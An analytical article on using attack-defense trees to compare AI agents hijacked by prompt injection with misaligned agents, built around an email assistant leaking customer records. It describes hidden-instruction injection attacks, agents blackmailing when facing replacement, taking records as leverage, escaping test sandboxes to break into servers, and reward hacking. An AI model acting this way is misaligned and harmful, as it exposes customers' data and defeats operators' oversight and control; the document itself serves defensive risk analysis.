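# Attack-defense trees for comparing misaligned AI agents with hijacked ones

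## How an agent can be hijacked or misaligned, and what an attack-defense tree shows

An attack-defense tree is a diagram that shows the steps that lead to one harmful event and the defenses that block them. Security analysts draw these trees to find out which attacks a system still permits and which defenses are worth adding. Analysts now have a new kind of system to examine, the AI agent, which is an AI model that plans and acts through tools such as email, databases or a command line. An agent can harm its operator, the person or company that runs it, in two ways. An outsider can take it over by planting instructions in what it reads, or the agent can do harm on its own initiative.

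### Three causes of one leak

The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, stresses that an agent uses external tools to pursue goals for a user. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, list the usual parts: a language model that plans and acts on the plan, a memory that stores knowledge and past actions, and tools. Some tools only fetch information, for example by searching or reading a file, while others change something in the world, for example by sending an email or running a command.

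A company might use an AI assistant to answer customer email. The assistant reads each message, looks up the customer's orders in a database and sends a reply. One day it emails a customer's home address and payment history to a stranger.

The stranger may have arranged this by hiding instructions in an incoming message, such as a paragraph in white type on a white background that tells the assistant to look up a certain customer and mail the record to a certain address. The language model receives that paragraph in the same stream of text as the company's instructions, and nothing in the stream reliably separates commands from material to work on. Prompt injection means planting instructions in material an agent reads so that it follows them instead of its operator's. If the model obeys, the assistant becomes a hijacked agent, one that carries out an outsider's instructions after a successful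 injection. Kim and colleagues call this form of injection "indirect" because the attacker never talks to the agent and only alters something that the agent will later retrieve. In direct injection, the malicious text arrives through the user's input.

Attacks of this kind are no longer hypothetical. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot leak confidential data without any action by the user. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Two months later, *Hackers build zero-click attacks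 in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described three similar methods against Copilot, together named ReLeak, that also need no click from the victim.

The same leak could also start with the assistant. A misaligned agent pursues an aim its operator does not want, with no outsider directing it. The assistant might come across a plan to replace it and send customer records to an outside account to use as leverage. Evidence for such behavior comes mostly from staged tests. In 2025, Lynch and colleagues placed advanced models in simulated companies. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results as blackmail, unauthorized data access and deceptive reporting, none of which the models had been explicitly trained to do. The Frontier Model Forum uses "misaligned agent actions" more broadly, to include injections and errors that accumulate over a long task.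 The narrower sense is more useful for comparing threats because it separates the agent's own aims from an outsider's.

Finally, an agent may cause harm when neither it nor anyone else has a hostile aim. For example, an assistant might attach the wrong customer's record because two customers share a surname. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a similar real case, in which a coding assistant could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, collected all the variables on the computer instead, and leaked working passwords.

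Security departments have long used the word "insider" for someone or something that does harm using access the organization granted. A misaligned assistant fits this description, and the Frontier Model Forum lists insider threats among the risks of agents that companies deploy internally. A hijacked assistant fits only partly, because it combines an insider's access with an outsider's aim. Kim and colleagues use the similar term "internal adversary" for an attacker who has gained access to the agent's components, such as its memory or model, not for an agent that acts against its operator.

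### Why the log may not settle the cause

The assistant's action log may show the same entries whether the assistant was hijacked or misaligned: it read a message, queried the database and sent a message. Its job is to read mail from strangers, so finding a stranger's message in the log proves little. Beyond this toy case, Ahad and colleagues found that an agent with a poisoned memory can leave the same logs as a misaligned agent with a clean memory. An attribution tool identified the model as the cause in all 64 poisoning cases they gave it.

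A wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) attributes wrong diagnoses to records that contain only the final answer or action and omit the stored information and the source behind it. Operators may then retrain a model when they need to quarantine its memory. In the email case, a company that blames the model could spend weeks retraining it while the stranger's message stays in the inbox, where the next assistant can read it.

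More detailed records of an incident narrow down its possible causes. Ezell and colleagues sort these causes into system factors, such as training or standing instructions; contextual factors, such as a planted instruction; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. A single leak can involve all three, such as a weak input filter, a malicious email and a misreading. Each kind of cause requires different evidence. A copy of everything the agent read can reveal a planted instruction, while a log of changes to the model and its surrounding software can reveal a bad update. The reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out what to do, is relevant to all three, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action.

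Their analysis of EchoLeak shows that even when everyone agrees an injection took place, the reason the agent followed it can remain unknown. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's request, or it may have recognized them as malicious and complied anyway. The public advisories don't establish which happened. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning trace.

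With records of that kind, tracing an injection can work fairly well. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that works backward from a suspicious action. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to download a software release and upload it to a code repository. The release page contains a planted instruction, and the agent registers an attacker's access key and wipes its own working memory while carrying on with the upload, so malicious and legitimate steps alternate in the log. The tool compares each step with what the user's request would authorize and links the steps that depart from it. When Yao and colleagues mixed logs of successful attacks from two test collections with 9,000 ordinary tool calls, the tool located the injection's entry point with 94 percent accuracy. This is encouraging for investigators who have the user's request, the agent's reasoning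 and the results of every tool call on file. But the test measured only how well the tool finds an injection amid harmless activity, and it is harder to tell a hijacked agent from one misbehaving for reasons of its own.

So an analyst who wants to protect the email assistant often has no reliable count of past leaks by cause to start from. The analyst can instead use a tree to set out how each leak would have to happen.

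### The parts of a tree

The root, at the top of an attack-defense tree, is the harmful event. The analyst lists the ways to cause that event below the root, then the steps each way requires, and keeps breaking these down until the steps are simple enough to judge directly. These last steps are called leaves. Gates join the steps, and the attacker needs only one of the steps under an OR gate but all of those under an AND gate.

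*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) illustrates the gates with a safe. An OR gate joins the alternative ways to open it, such as picking the lock, learning the combination or cutting through the door. To learn the combination by eavesdropping, a burglar must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so an AND gate joins these two steps. The analyst gives each leaf a value, such as possible or impossible, a cost, or a probability, and then works up to the root, using a rule at each gate to combine the values below it.

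Each defense in the tree is attached to the attack step it blocks. The attacker may be able to counter that defense, and the defender may be able to counter the attacker's response, so a branch can alternate between the two sides for several levels. Diagrams usually show attack steps as circles and defenses as rectangles, with a dotted line from each defense to the step it counters.

A small example comes from Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*. The root is an attack on a server, and under it an OR gate joins three branches:

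- An insider attacks. This branch has an AND gate: the insider needs a connection to the internal network and valid user credentials. (The insider borrows a colleague's credentials, to make detection harder.)
- An outsider attacks over the network. A properly configured firewall counters this step.
- A thief carries the server away.

Installing the firewall closes the outsider's branch but not the insider's or the thief's. Under an OR gate, one open branch is enough, so the attacker can still win. People naturally strengthen the defense they already have in mind, and even a tree this small shows why that is a mistake. Schneier drew the same lesson from a larger tree for PGP, an email encryption program. Users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but the tree showed far easier attacks, such as recording what the victim types.

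A tree includes only what its author put there. Schneier advised passing a draft to other people, possibly over several months, and admitted that one may still forget an attack. Fault trees in engineering have the same limit. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) note in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a tree covers only the faults its analyst judged realistic.

### From missiles to computer security

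Attack-defense trees descend from fault trees, which Bell Laboratories developed in 1962 to study the launch control system of the Minuteman I missile, according to IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis*. A fault tree starts from an undesired event, such as an engine failure, and works back through AND and OR gates to the faults that could cause it. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that a calculation early in the Apollo program gave the moon missions an unacceptably low probability of success, which put NASA off numerical risk analysis until after the Challenger accident of 1986. The nuclear industry adopted such analysis after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the American nuclear regulator published a handbook on fault trees in 1981. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) traces the move into security to 1991, when Weiss introduced "threat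 logic trees", which deal with attackers instead of failing parts. Salter and colleagues used the name "attack trees" in 1998, though many writers credit it to Schneier, whose article appeared the following year. In 2006 Bistarelli and colleagues attached countermeasures to the leaves of the tree. In 2010 Kordy and others introduced attack-defense trees, in which a defense can attach to any step and can itself meet a counterattack. The survey lists more than 30 related methods as of 2012, with applications that include voting systems and industrial control.

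### Where an AI agent belongs in the tree

The email assistant does not fit the server tree well. It has an internal connection and valid credentials from deployment, so both leaves of the insider branch are already satisfied. The firewall does little to stop an outsider from hijacking the assistant, because the instructions arrive in ordinary email, and no outsider is involved if the assistant is misaligned.

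An analyst could draw a new tree with the leak of customer records at the root. An AND gate would join three conditions: something leads the assistant to leak the records, it can read them, and it can send them out. Under the first condition, an OR gate would join the planted instruction, the assistant's own aim, and the plain mistake. The analyst could then add defenses. The Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, restricting which parts of the inbox an agent can read, and allowing outgoing mail only to approved recipients. The rule about senders belongs under the planted instruction, and the rule about recipients belongs under the sending condition because it applies whatever caused the leak.

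Deciding what to write on the leaves is harder. Schneier insisted that a tree is useful only with knowledge of the attackers' skill, money, access and willingness to take risks. For example, an analyst worried about organized crime has to consider the branches for bribery and blackmail, but can usually ignore them if the expected attackers are bored graduate students. An analyst can at least begin to describe these traits for an outsider who plants instructions, but it is much less clear what the corresponding description of a misaligned agent would contain.

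Analysts could use a single attack-defense tree to cover both hijacked and misaligned agents and rank the defenses against them, because the two threats share the harmful event and many of the steps toward it. They could instead model the misaligned agent as a separate kind of adversary, with its own knowledge and opportunities, because a branch drawn for an outside attacker may not describe it accurately. In the most cautious approach, analysts don't estimate how likely the agent is to act against its operator. They assume that it will do the worst its access allows and check only whether the defenses would hold.

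## The case for putting both threats in one tree

A customer whose address and payment history reach a stranger suffers the same loss whether an outsider hijacked the assistant or the assistant acted on an aim of its own. Both threats also need one of the assistant's few ways to send data out of the company. Because they share this harm and the last steps toward it, an analyst can use a single tree to calculate one likelihood for the leak, see how much of it comes from each threat, and find the defenses that work against both. The analyst can also defend the shared steps without first determining who caused the last leak, which is often unclear from the logs.

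### Shared exits and shared defenses

The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the American standards agency NIST, already puts the two threats side by side. It covers attacks such as prompt injection, models with planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that pursue misaligned objectives. It then asks developers about controls for agents in general, without separate questions for each threat. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* defines a "rogue action" as one that departs from the user's intent, either by accident or because of an injection. That definition leaves out agents that pursue their own aims, so it supports merging hijacks with mistakes more than merging hijacks with misalignment.

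*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) catalogs the "agentic insider threat", an agent that training has left with a subtly wrong goal, alongside outside attacks. The survey describes each threat by the attacker's position, knowledge, goal and persistence, but for the insider threat it lists the position as "none" and the knowledge as not applicable.

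Engineering practice is better evidence than shared headings. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a safeguard for the company's coding agent. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, it follows a planted instruction, or it pursues a goal of its own. The remedy in all four cases is to block the action. A second AI model, the classifier, checks risky commands before they run. It receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read.

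Suppose a file contains a planted instruction to send a project's stored credentials to a web address, and the agent obeys. The classifier's input doesn't include the file, but the classifier can still block the command because the user didn't ask for anything like it. A misaligned agent sending the credentials to that address would issue the same command, and the classifier could block it for the same reason.

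Anthropic tested the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and on 52 real cases of overeager behavior. The classifier missed 5.7 percent of the artificial attempts and 17 percent of the real cases. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Neither test used a misaligned agent, and Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see such agents in practice. The argument that one block covers both threats therefore rests on the design. It's a good argument, but the error rates don't carry over to a misaligned agent.

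Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) come closest to putting both threats in one tree in *MATRA*. They modeled a developer who runs an online booking service and lets OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, answer customer email and query the booking database. In their tree, a leak of customer records requires both that someone manipulates the agent and that the data leaves the system. They rated the damage once for all hostile sources, reasoning that the damage from a given compromise doesn't depend on who the attacker is.

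The leak starts with a customer who hides instructions in an email attachment. The agent reads the attachment, looks up other customers' records and sends them out. It could send them with a command-line tool, by email, or inside an image link that the developer's chat program loads automatically. The leak scored 9, the top of the scale. Van hamme and colleagues then put the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network access. This closed the command-line route, but the email and image routes run outside the sandbox, so the score stayed at 9. It fell to 3 only after they added a list of approved email recipients and a filter for links that carry data. The hidden instructions remained as likely to work as before, since the agent has to read customers' email.

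A recipient list works the same way whatever the agent's reason for writing to a stranger. If a misaligned agent used the same exits as a hijacked one, the list and the filter would block it at the same point. A shared tree helps show where one defense works against both threats in this way.

Van hamme and colleagues also built trees for harm without an attacker. These have the same shape, but with a model error in place of the manipulation. In one, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the agent cancels the paid ones too, as if the word "unpaid" were missing. Giving the agent read-only access to the database reduces this risk from 6 to 3. The same restriction would stop an outsider's planted instruction from changing the bookings.

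But their trees contain no misaligned agent. The threat sources are a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and accident, so an analyst would have to add the agent's own aim as another way to meet the first condition. Their ratings also show that the severity of "the same harm" can depend on its source. They rated the loss of access keys as high-impact if an attacker causes it and low-impact if it's an accident. They rated corrupted booking records as high-impact from an attacker and moderate from an accident, but they used the high rating to score the mistaken cancellation because each scenario takes the worst rating across all sources. With the accident rating, the risk would have been 4 instead of 6. A root with one value for damage suits threats that do similar damage. A misaligned agent that leaks records to use as leverage probably does damage similar to an attacker's,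 but the customer record attached by mistake probably doesn't.

### Accidents and attacks in one diagram

Safety engineers earlier faced a similar decision about whether to put broken parts and deliberate attacks in the same diagram. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) surveys several ways to merge fault trees with attack trees. In one, an analyst draws an attack tree beneath a fault that could happen by accident, to show how someone could cause it on purpose. For example, a burglar might set off a fire alarm because the alarm releases a safety lock. The analyst can calculate one probability for the event at the top of the tree if the probabilities of the basic faults and attack steps are known.

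Later trees also include defenses. In *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) represent attack steps and accidental failures as distinct kinds of leaf and let a defense work against either or both. Analysts can query the tree precisely, for example to check whether an attack alone can bring a system down or whether some part must also fail. One of their examples is Gridshield, a system that keeps car chargers from overloading a power grid. Although its tree contained no probabilities, they concluded from it that a large-scale attack was unlikely without an insider's help.

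A case study of a ground station service for satellites shows the benefit of a shared diagram. *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Diale and colleagues, 2025) lists 22 small combinations of attacks and failures that could disrupt the commands sent to a satellite or the data that comes back. One defense, labeled TSA, works against an ordinary software bug. Together with a tool that scans a program's dependencies, it also works against an attack through a software supplier. If the safety staff and the security staff had drawn separate trees, each would have seen only part of TSA's value. The list also shows that six of the 22 combinations have no defense, including an insider attack and a human error.

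This precedent is encouraging but limited. Unlike a software bug, a misaligned agent has an aim, so it is not simply another faulty part. The merged trees are also less unified than they look. A 2023 survey by Nicoletti and colleagues, cited in the satellite study, found that models of this type mostly combine parts from older methods and that none of their measures was designed for the way accidents and attacks interact. The engineers have shown that very different causes can share a diagram and a top event, but whether one calculation can cover them all depends on the rules at the gates.

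### The rules at the gates

An attack-defense tree has two players. Kordy and colleagues use "proponent" for the player whose goal is at the root and "opponent" for the other. With a leak at the root, the proponent is the attacker and the opponent is the company, but the roles would be reversed if the root were "protect the records". Each leaf is an action by one player.

The simplest thing to work out is whether a given set of actions leads to the leak. Write 1 for an action that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025), in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*, define a structure function, which takes these ones and zeros and gives a 1 or 0 for every point in the tree:

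- A leaf has the value of its own action.
- An AND gate is 1 if everything directly below it is 1.
- An OR gate is 1 if at least one thing directly below it is 1.
- A countermeasure gate is 1 if the attack step is 1 and the defense against it is 0.

The email assistant needs four leaves. Let M mean that a message with planted instructions arrives, O that the agent obeys it, U that the agent tries to leak the records unprompted, and C that a channel to the outside is open. The structure function at the root is then

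leak = ((M AND O) OR U) AND C.

Unlike the tree sketched earlier, this one omits the condition that the assistant can read the records, because the assistant has to read them every day to do its job. It also omits plain mistakes, so that only the two threats remain.

If a planted message arrives, the agent obeys it and the channel is open, then M, O and C are 1. The inner AND, the OR and the final AND all give 1, so the records leak. The rule about approved recipients, R, changes C to (C AND NOT R), assuming for simplicity that the rule closes the channel completely. When R is 1, this part is always 0, so the records don't leak whatever the values of the other leaves. The rule about trusted senders, S, changes M to (M AND NOT S). When S is 1, the hijacking branch is 0, but the records still leak if U and C are 1.

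The same gate can also represent weaknesses in the defenses themselves. In an example by Copae and colleagues, regular software updates prevent an attacker from stealing a user's password through a software flaw or weak access controls. But an attacker who tampers with the internet's address system can stop the updates from arriving, so the updates count as a defense only if this tampering has the value 0.

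An analyst can find shared steps from the structure function alone. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) defines a minimal attack as a set of steps that reaches the root and would fail with any step removed. The email tree has two minimal attacks, {M, O, C} and {U, C}. The open channel, C, is the only step in both, so it is the only single step that would stop both threats if completely blocked. This conclusion requires no estimate of how likely an agent is to turn on its operator, so it may be the best argument for a joint tree for anyone who distrusts such estimates.

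### From yes or no to numbers

Most analysts want more than a yes or no. They want to know how likely a leak is, or how much an attacker would have to spend on it. For each such quantity, Kordy and colleagues define an attribute domain, which consists of the permitted values and a rule for combining them at each type of gate. A full domain has six rules, since each player has OR, AND and countermeasure gates. The bottom-up calculation applies these rules from the leaves to the root. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that it visits each point in the tree once, so the work grows only in proportion to the tree's size. (It can go wrong if the same step appears in several places.)

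The table gives the rules for three common quantities at the attacker's gates, where x and y are the values of the parts below the gate.

| Quantity | OR gate | AND gate | Countermeasure gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | x + y − xy | x × y | x × (1 − y), where y is the probability that the defense works |
| Minimum cost | the smaller of x and y | x + y | x + y, where y is the cost of defeating the defense |
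| Minimum skill | the smaller of x and y | the larger of x and y | the larger of x and y, where y is the skill needed to defeat the defense |

The probability rule for OR subtracts xy because adding x and y would double-count the cases in which both events happen. An attacker takes the cheapest option under an OR gate but has to pay for every step under an AND gate. Skill doesn't add up the way cost does, because someone good enough for the hardest step can also do the easier ones.

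The AND and OR rules for combining cost and skill are swapped at the defender's gates. If either of two defenses is enough to stop an attack, the attacker has to defeat both, so the costs of defeating them add up. If the defender needs both to work, the attacker can defeat whichever costs less. A defense that no attacker can defeat has an infinite cost, which rules out that branch as long as another is open.

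The server tree from Kordy and colleagues shows how much the choice of quantity matters. Suppose an internal connection costs the attacker €100, a colleague's credentials cost €200, and stealing the server costs €400. The insider branch costs €100 + €200 = €300, and the firewall makes the outsider branch infinitely expensive. The insider's route is therefore the cheapest of the three.

In the probability calculation, every leaf has the value 0.4, including the firewall, which therefore works only 40 percent of the time. The insider succeeds with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the thief with 0.4, and the outsider with 0.4 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.24. The OR rule combines these into an overall probability of about 0.617. The theft is the most likely route, and the outsider, who had dropped out of the cost calculation, is more likely to succeed than the insider. Both results are correct, since one measures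 cost and the other measures probability.

### Why a vague question has no answer

Kordy and colleagues use the question "What are the costs?" to show why analysts get stuck on a tree. The question doesn't specify whether the costs are the attacker's or the defender's, so analysts don't know which values to write on the leaves. "What are the attacker's costs?" is still incomplete, because analysts have no rule for the OR gates until they know whether to look for the minimum, maximum or average. They also need to know how the steps are carried out. If a burglar can use one crowbar for two doors, adding the cost of two crowbars gives the wrong total.

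A complete question would be "What are the minimum costs of the attacker, assuming that tools can't be reused?" In the calculation, "costs" determines the permitted values, "minimum" sets the rule for a choice, "of the attacker" identifies the player that rule applies to, and the assumption about tools sets the rule for steps that must all succeed.

From case studies and earlier papers, Kordy and colleagues sorted the questions people ask into three classes:

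- Questions about one player, such as the attacker's minimum cost, time or skill. The player in question may know little about the other side, so the calculation assumes the worst about what the other side will do.
- Questions whose answer for one player gives the answer for the other. If an attack succeeds with probability 0.2, the defense succeeds with probability 0.8. Whether an attack is possible at all also belongs here.
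- Questions from the viewpoint of a third party, such as how much electricity the whole conflict uses. An attack and the firewall against it both consume power, so their values add up even though the players oppose each other.

For AI agents, a question about one player in this classification requires deciding who that player is, an issue outside the scope of the 2012 paper. "What is the minimum cost to the attacker?" is a complete question for a server, but for the email assistant it must also specify whether the attacker is an outsider or the assistant itself.

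Suppose an outsider would have to spend €250 on a message that hijacks an agent. A misaligned agent already has its access and pays nothing, so an analyst might enter its cost as zero. The OR gate takes the smaller value, so the minimum cost of a leak is zero however much the company raises the outsider's cost. If the analyst instead enters infinity because nobody can buy this attack, the misaligned agent drops out of the calculation. Assigning a value for skill raises the same problem.

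When advocates of a single tree promise a common scale for both threats, they should mean probability. The probability of a leak this quarter can be defined without reference to an attacker's budget or ability, and each branch can contribute to it in its own way.

### One leak, calculated step by step

The following example uses invented numbers. They serve only to show the calculation, and all of them refer to one quarter of a year.

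| Leaf | Probability |
|---|---|
| A message with planted instructions arrives (M) | 0.5 |
| The agent obeys it (O) | 0.04 |
| The agent tries to leak the records unprompted (U) | 0.005 |
| A channel to the outside is open (C) | 0.8 |

The calculation starts at the bottom of the tree and has three steps:

1. Hijacking requires both the message and the agent's obedience, so the AND rule applies: 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.
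2. Either hijacking or misalignment is enough to start the leak, so the OR rule applies: 0.02 + 0.005 − (0.02 × 0.005) = 0.025 − 0.0001 = 0.0249.
3. The attempt succeeds only if a channel is open, so the AND rule applies again: 0.0249 × 0.8 = 0.01992.

The company has about a 2.0 percent chance of a leak each quarter.

The tree also shows where the risk comes from. With the misaligned branch removed, the result is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, or 1.6 percent. With the hijacking branch removed, it is 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004, or 0.4 percent. Hijacking therefore supplies about four fifths of the risk. (The two figures add up to slightly more than the total because both threats could occur in the same quarter.)

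Two separate trees would contain the same information in a less useful form. Closing the channel would remove a risk of 1.6 percent in the hijacking tree and 0.4 percent in the misalignment tree, but someone would still have to notice that both figures referred to the same channel. The joint tree shows the full reduction of 2.0 percent, which matters when the company compares defenses.

A joint tree shows this only with the right rule at the OR gate. This literature uses "probability" in two ways. The calculation above gives the probability that at least one attack succeeds. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues also describe a common alternative, the probability of the single most likely attack, in which an OR gate takes the larger value instead of combining the two. For the email assistant, this gives the larger of 0.02 and 0.005, multiplied by 0.8, which is 1.6 percent instead of 2.0 percent.

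The difference of 0.4 points is the misaligned agent's whole contribution. The likeliest-attack rule leaves it out of the result, even though the misaligned branch is in the diagram. An analyst could lower the estimate for misalignment from 0.005 to zero, or raise it almost to 0.02, and the result would still be 1.6 percent.

The scoring by Van hamme and colleagues also has this property. It takes the highest likelihood among the alternative ways to meet a condition, then the lowest among the conditions that must all hold. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths combine, so they recommend then reviewing all feasible paths together. This review is essential for a tree that compares a common threat with a rare one.

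### What the calculation takes for granted

The accuracy of the 2.0 percent result depends on its four inputs, and the split between the threats is especially sensitive to the estimate for the misaligned agent. If this agent's probability of trying to leak the records is 0.02 instead of 0.005, the two threats are equally large and the total rises to about 3.2 percent. Even with perfect inputs, the result could be wrong, because the rules for combining them at the gates also rest on assumptions.

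The probability rules assume that the leaves are independent, meaning that one event doesn't change the probability of another. Kordy and colleagues note in their survey of attack trees that cost, time and skill are simple to calculate from the leaves, while probability needs an extra assumption of this kind. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.04 doesn't require independence if 0.04 is defined as the probability that the agent obeys a planted message once it has arrived. Multiplying by 0.8 is less safe, because it assumes that the channel is open just as often when an outsider or the agent is trying to use it as at any other time.

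The values are also fixed for the whole quarter. The tree has one entry for the arrival of a planted message, so a quarter with ten planted messages counts the same as a quarter with one, even though the agent has ten chances to obey. The 0.04 doesn't change if attackers learn from their failures, and the 0.005 doesn't change if the company gives the agent a new task or a new model.

Finally, the calculation allows only two players. The company is one, and the outsider and the misaligned agent together are the other. The formula treats the agent's attempt to leak the records as another option for the attacker, alongside the planted message, although the outsider can't choose it and may not know it exists.

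## The case for modeling the agent as a separate kind of adversary

The formula for the email leak treats the outsider and the misaligned assistant as one attacker, but they have little in common except the leak. The outsider starts with no access and has to get a message to the assistant, persuade it to obey and find a way to get the records out. The misaligned assistant already has the company's credentials, knows where the records are, and can try again tomorrow without spending anything. If cost, skill and motive have no clear meaning for a misaligned assistant, adding it to a tree built for outsiders produces numbers nobody can interpret.

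### Access, cost, skill and motive

A misaligned agent differs most plainly from an attacker who hijacks one in its access, one of the traits Schneier wanted analysts to describe. Kim and colleagues sort attackers by what they can reach at the time of the attack, and they regard access to an agent's memory or model as the strongest and least practical assumption. A misaligned agent has that access from the start. Franqueira and van Eck, who studied human insiders, say insider attacks so often succeed because insiders have authorized access, and they set out insiders' strategies in four dedicated trees.

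Cost is harder to define. An outsider whose message fails has to write another, and each attempt risks alerting the company. The assistant handles customer records all day, so every email gives it another opportunity. The company also pays for its computing.

A skill value wouldn't distinguish a dangerous assistant from a safe one. For the assistant, even the hardest step is only looking up a record or sending an email, which the company employs it to do, so any assistant good enough for the job is good enough to leak the records.

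Analysts at least have some idea what human attackers want. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) describes an employee whose aim might be fraud, data theft, espionage or whistle-blowing, and who wants to avoid getting caught. Audits and penalties are useful because of that wish to avoid getting caught. Ibrahim, Rehwald and colleagues (2020) also rely on it in *Causal Model Extraction from Attack Trees to Attribute Malicious Insiders Attacks*. They expect prevention to fail often, because insiders need their privileges to do their jobs, so they use attack trees to hold the culprit accountable afterwards. It's unclear whether accountability would deter an AI agent. A company can withdraw a model that misbehaves, but in the staged tests by Lynch and colleagues, some models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. The threat of withdrawal might therefore give an agent a reason to misbehave.

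Researchers who study human insiders already make a similar distinction. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (Homoliak, Toffalini et al., 2018) describes an earlier taxonomy that separates "traitors", who misuse their own access, from "masqueraders", who act under someone else's identity. A misaligned assistant resembles a traitor, and a hijacked one resembles a masquerader, although no one has stolen its password. According to that taxonomy, a profile of a user's habits on one computer may be enough to expose a masquerader, while detecting traitors also requires monitoring the network. Traitors are harder to detect from such a profile because they are the account's real owners, whereas masqueraders tend to depart from the owner's habits. A company that profiles its assistant's normal behavior has the same difficulty if the assistant was already misaligned when the profiling began.

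The comparison with employees can also weaken the case for a new category. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that misaligned models in government agencies can pose a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of human staff, and that insider-risk programs have yet to adapt. If so, analysts should move the misaligned agent from the outsider's branch to the insider's, which many trees already have. This works well for access and damage but less well for motive, because most of what security departments know about why insiders betray their employers comes from people with debts, grievances and careers.

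### Two sides and three parties

Even with suitable leaf values, the tree has room for only two sides. The technical report *Attack–Defense Trees and Two-Player Binary Zero-Sum Extensive Form Games Are Equivalent* (2010) equates these trees with games in which two players move in turn, one of them wins, and whatever one gains the other loses.

The assistant doesn't fit on either the attacker's or the defender's side. It works for the company and acts as a defense when it ignores a planted instruction, but it performs an attack step when it obeys one. The formula for the leak obscures this by assigning the assistant's obedience to the attacker, an outsider who can only try to bring it about.

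The outsider and the misaligned assistant also have different goals, so they don't form a single attacker. The outsider wins if the records reach its address. An assistant that wants the records as leverage wins if it can threaten to publish them, and it might block the outsider's theft because the threat is weak once the records are public. A misaligned assistant may also share most of the company's goals. If it wants to close as many customer cases as possible, both it and the company benefit on most days, which a zero-sum game can't represent.

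Treating the agent and the hijacker as a single attacker doesn't affect the probability of a leak, which is the same whoever wanted the records out. It causes problems for questions about the attacker's choices, such as which route is cheapest or where the attacker will turn once the company closes a route. The calculation then selects the best option for one attacker who can use every branch, and no such attacker exists.

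One alternative is to drop the tree and model the insider's decisions directly. *Insider threat modeling* gives an example in which an organization first chooses between monitoring tools, staff training and random audits. The insider then chooses a small, medium or large attack, which succeeds or fails, and the organization may or may not detect it. Finally, the organization decides whether to upgrade its defenses. This gives the insider its own aims and options, but the model still has only two decision-makers, so an analyst who wanted to include the outsider, the assistant and the company would have to add a third.

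### The July 2026 incident

The main real case of agents acting against their operator's wishes occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and presents it as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions that no human directed.

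Hugging Face was the main victim. OpenAI's technical report says agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* also lists as victims a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, a user of another service that OpenAI did not name, and OpenAI itself, where agents could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

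OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test agents ran without the safety classifiers, standing instructions and automatic reviews that restrain OpenAI's public products, and its monitoring of models' reasoning did not cover these tests. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer on the same test. The incident is therefore good evidence of what such agents can do, but the owner of an email assistant can't use it to estimate how often to expect such behavior.

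OpenAI attributes the behavior mainly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its trainers did not intend. Some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods as they kept working. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior.

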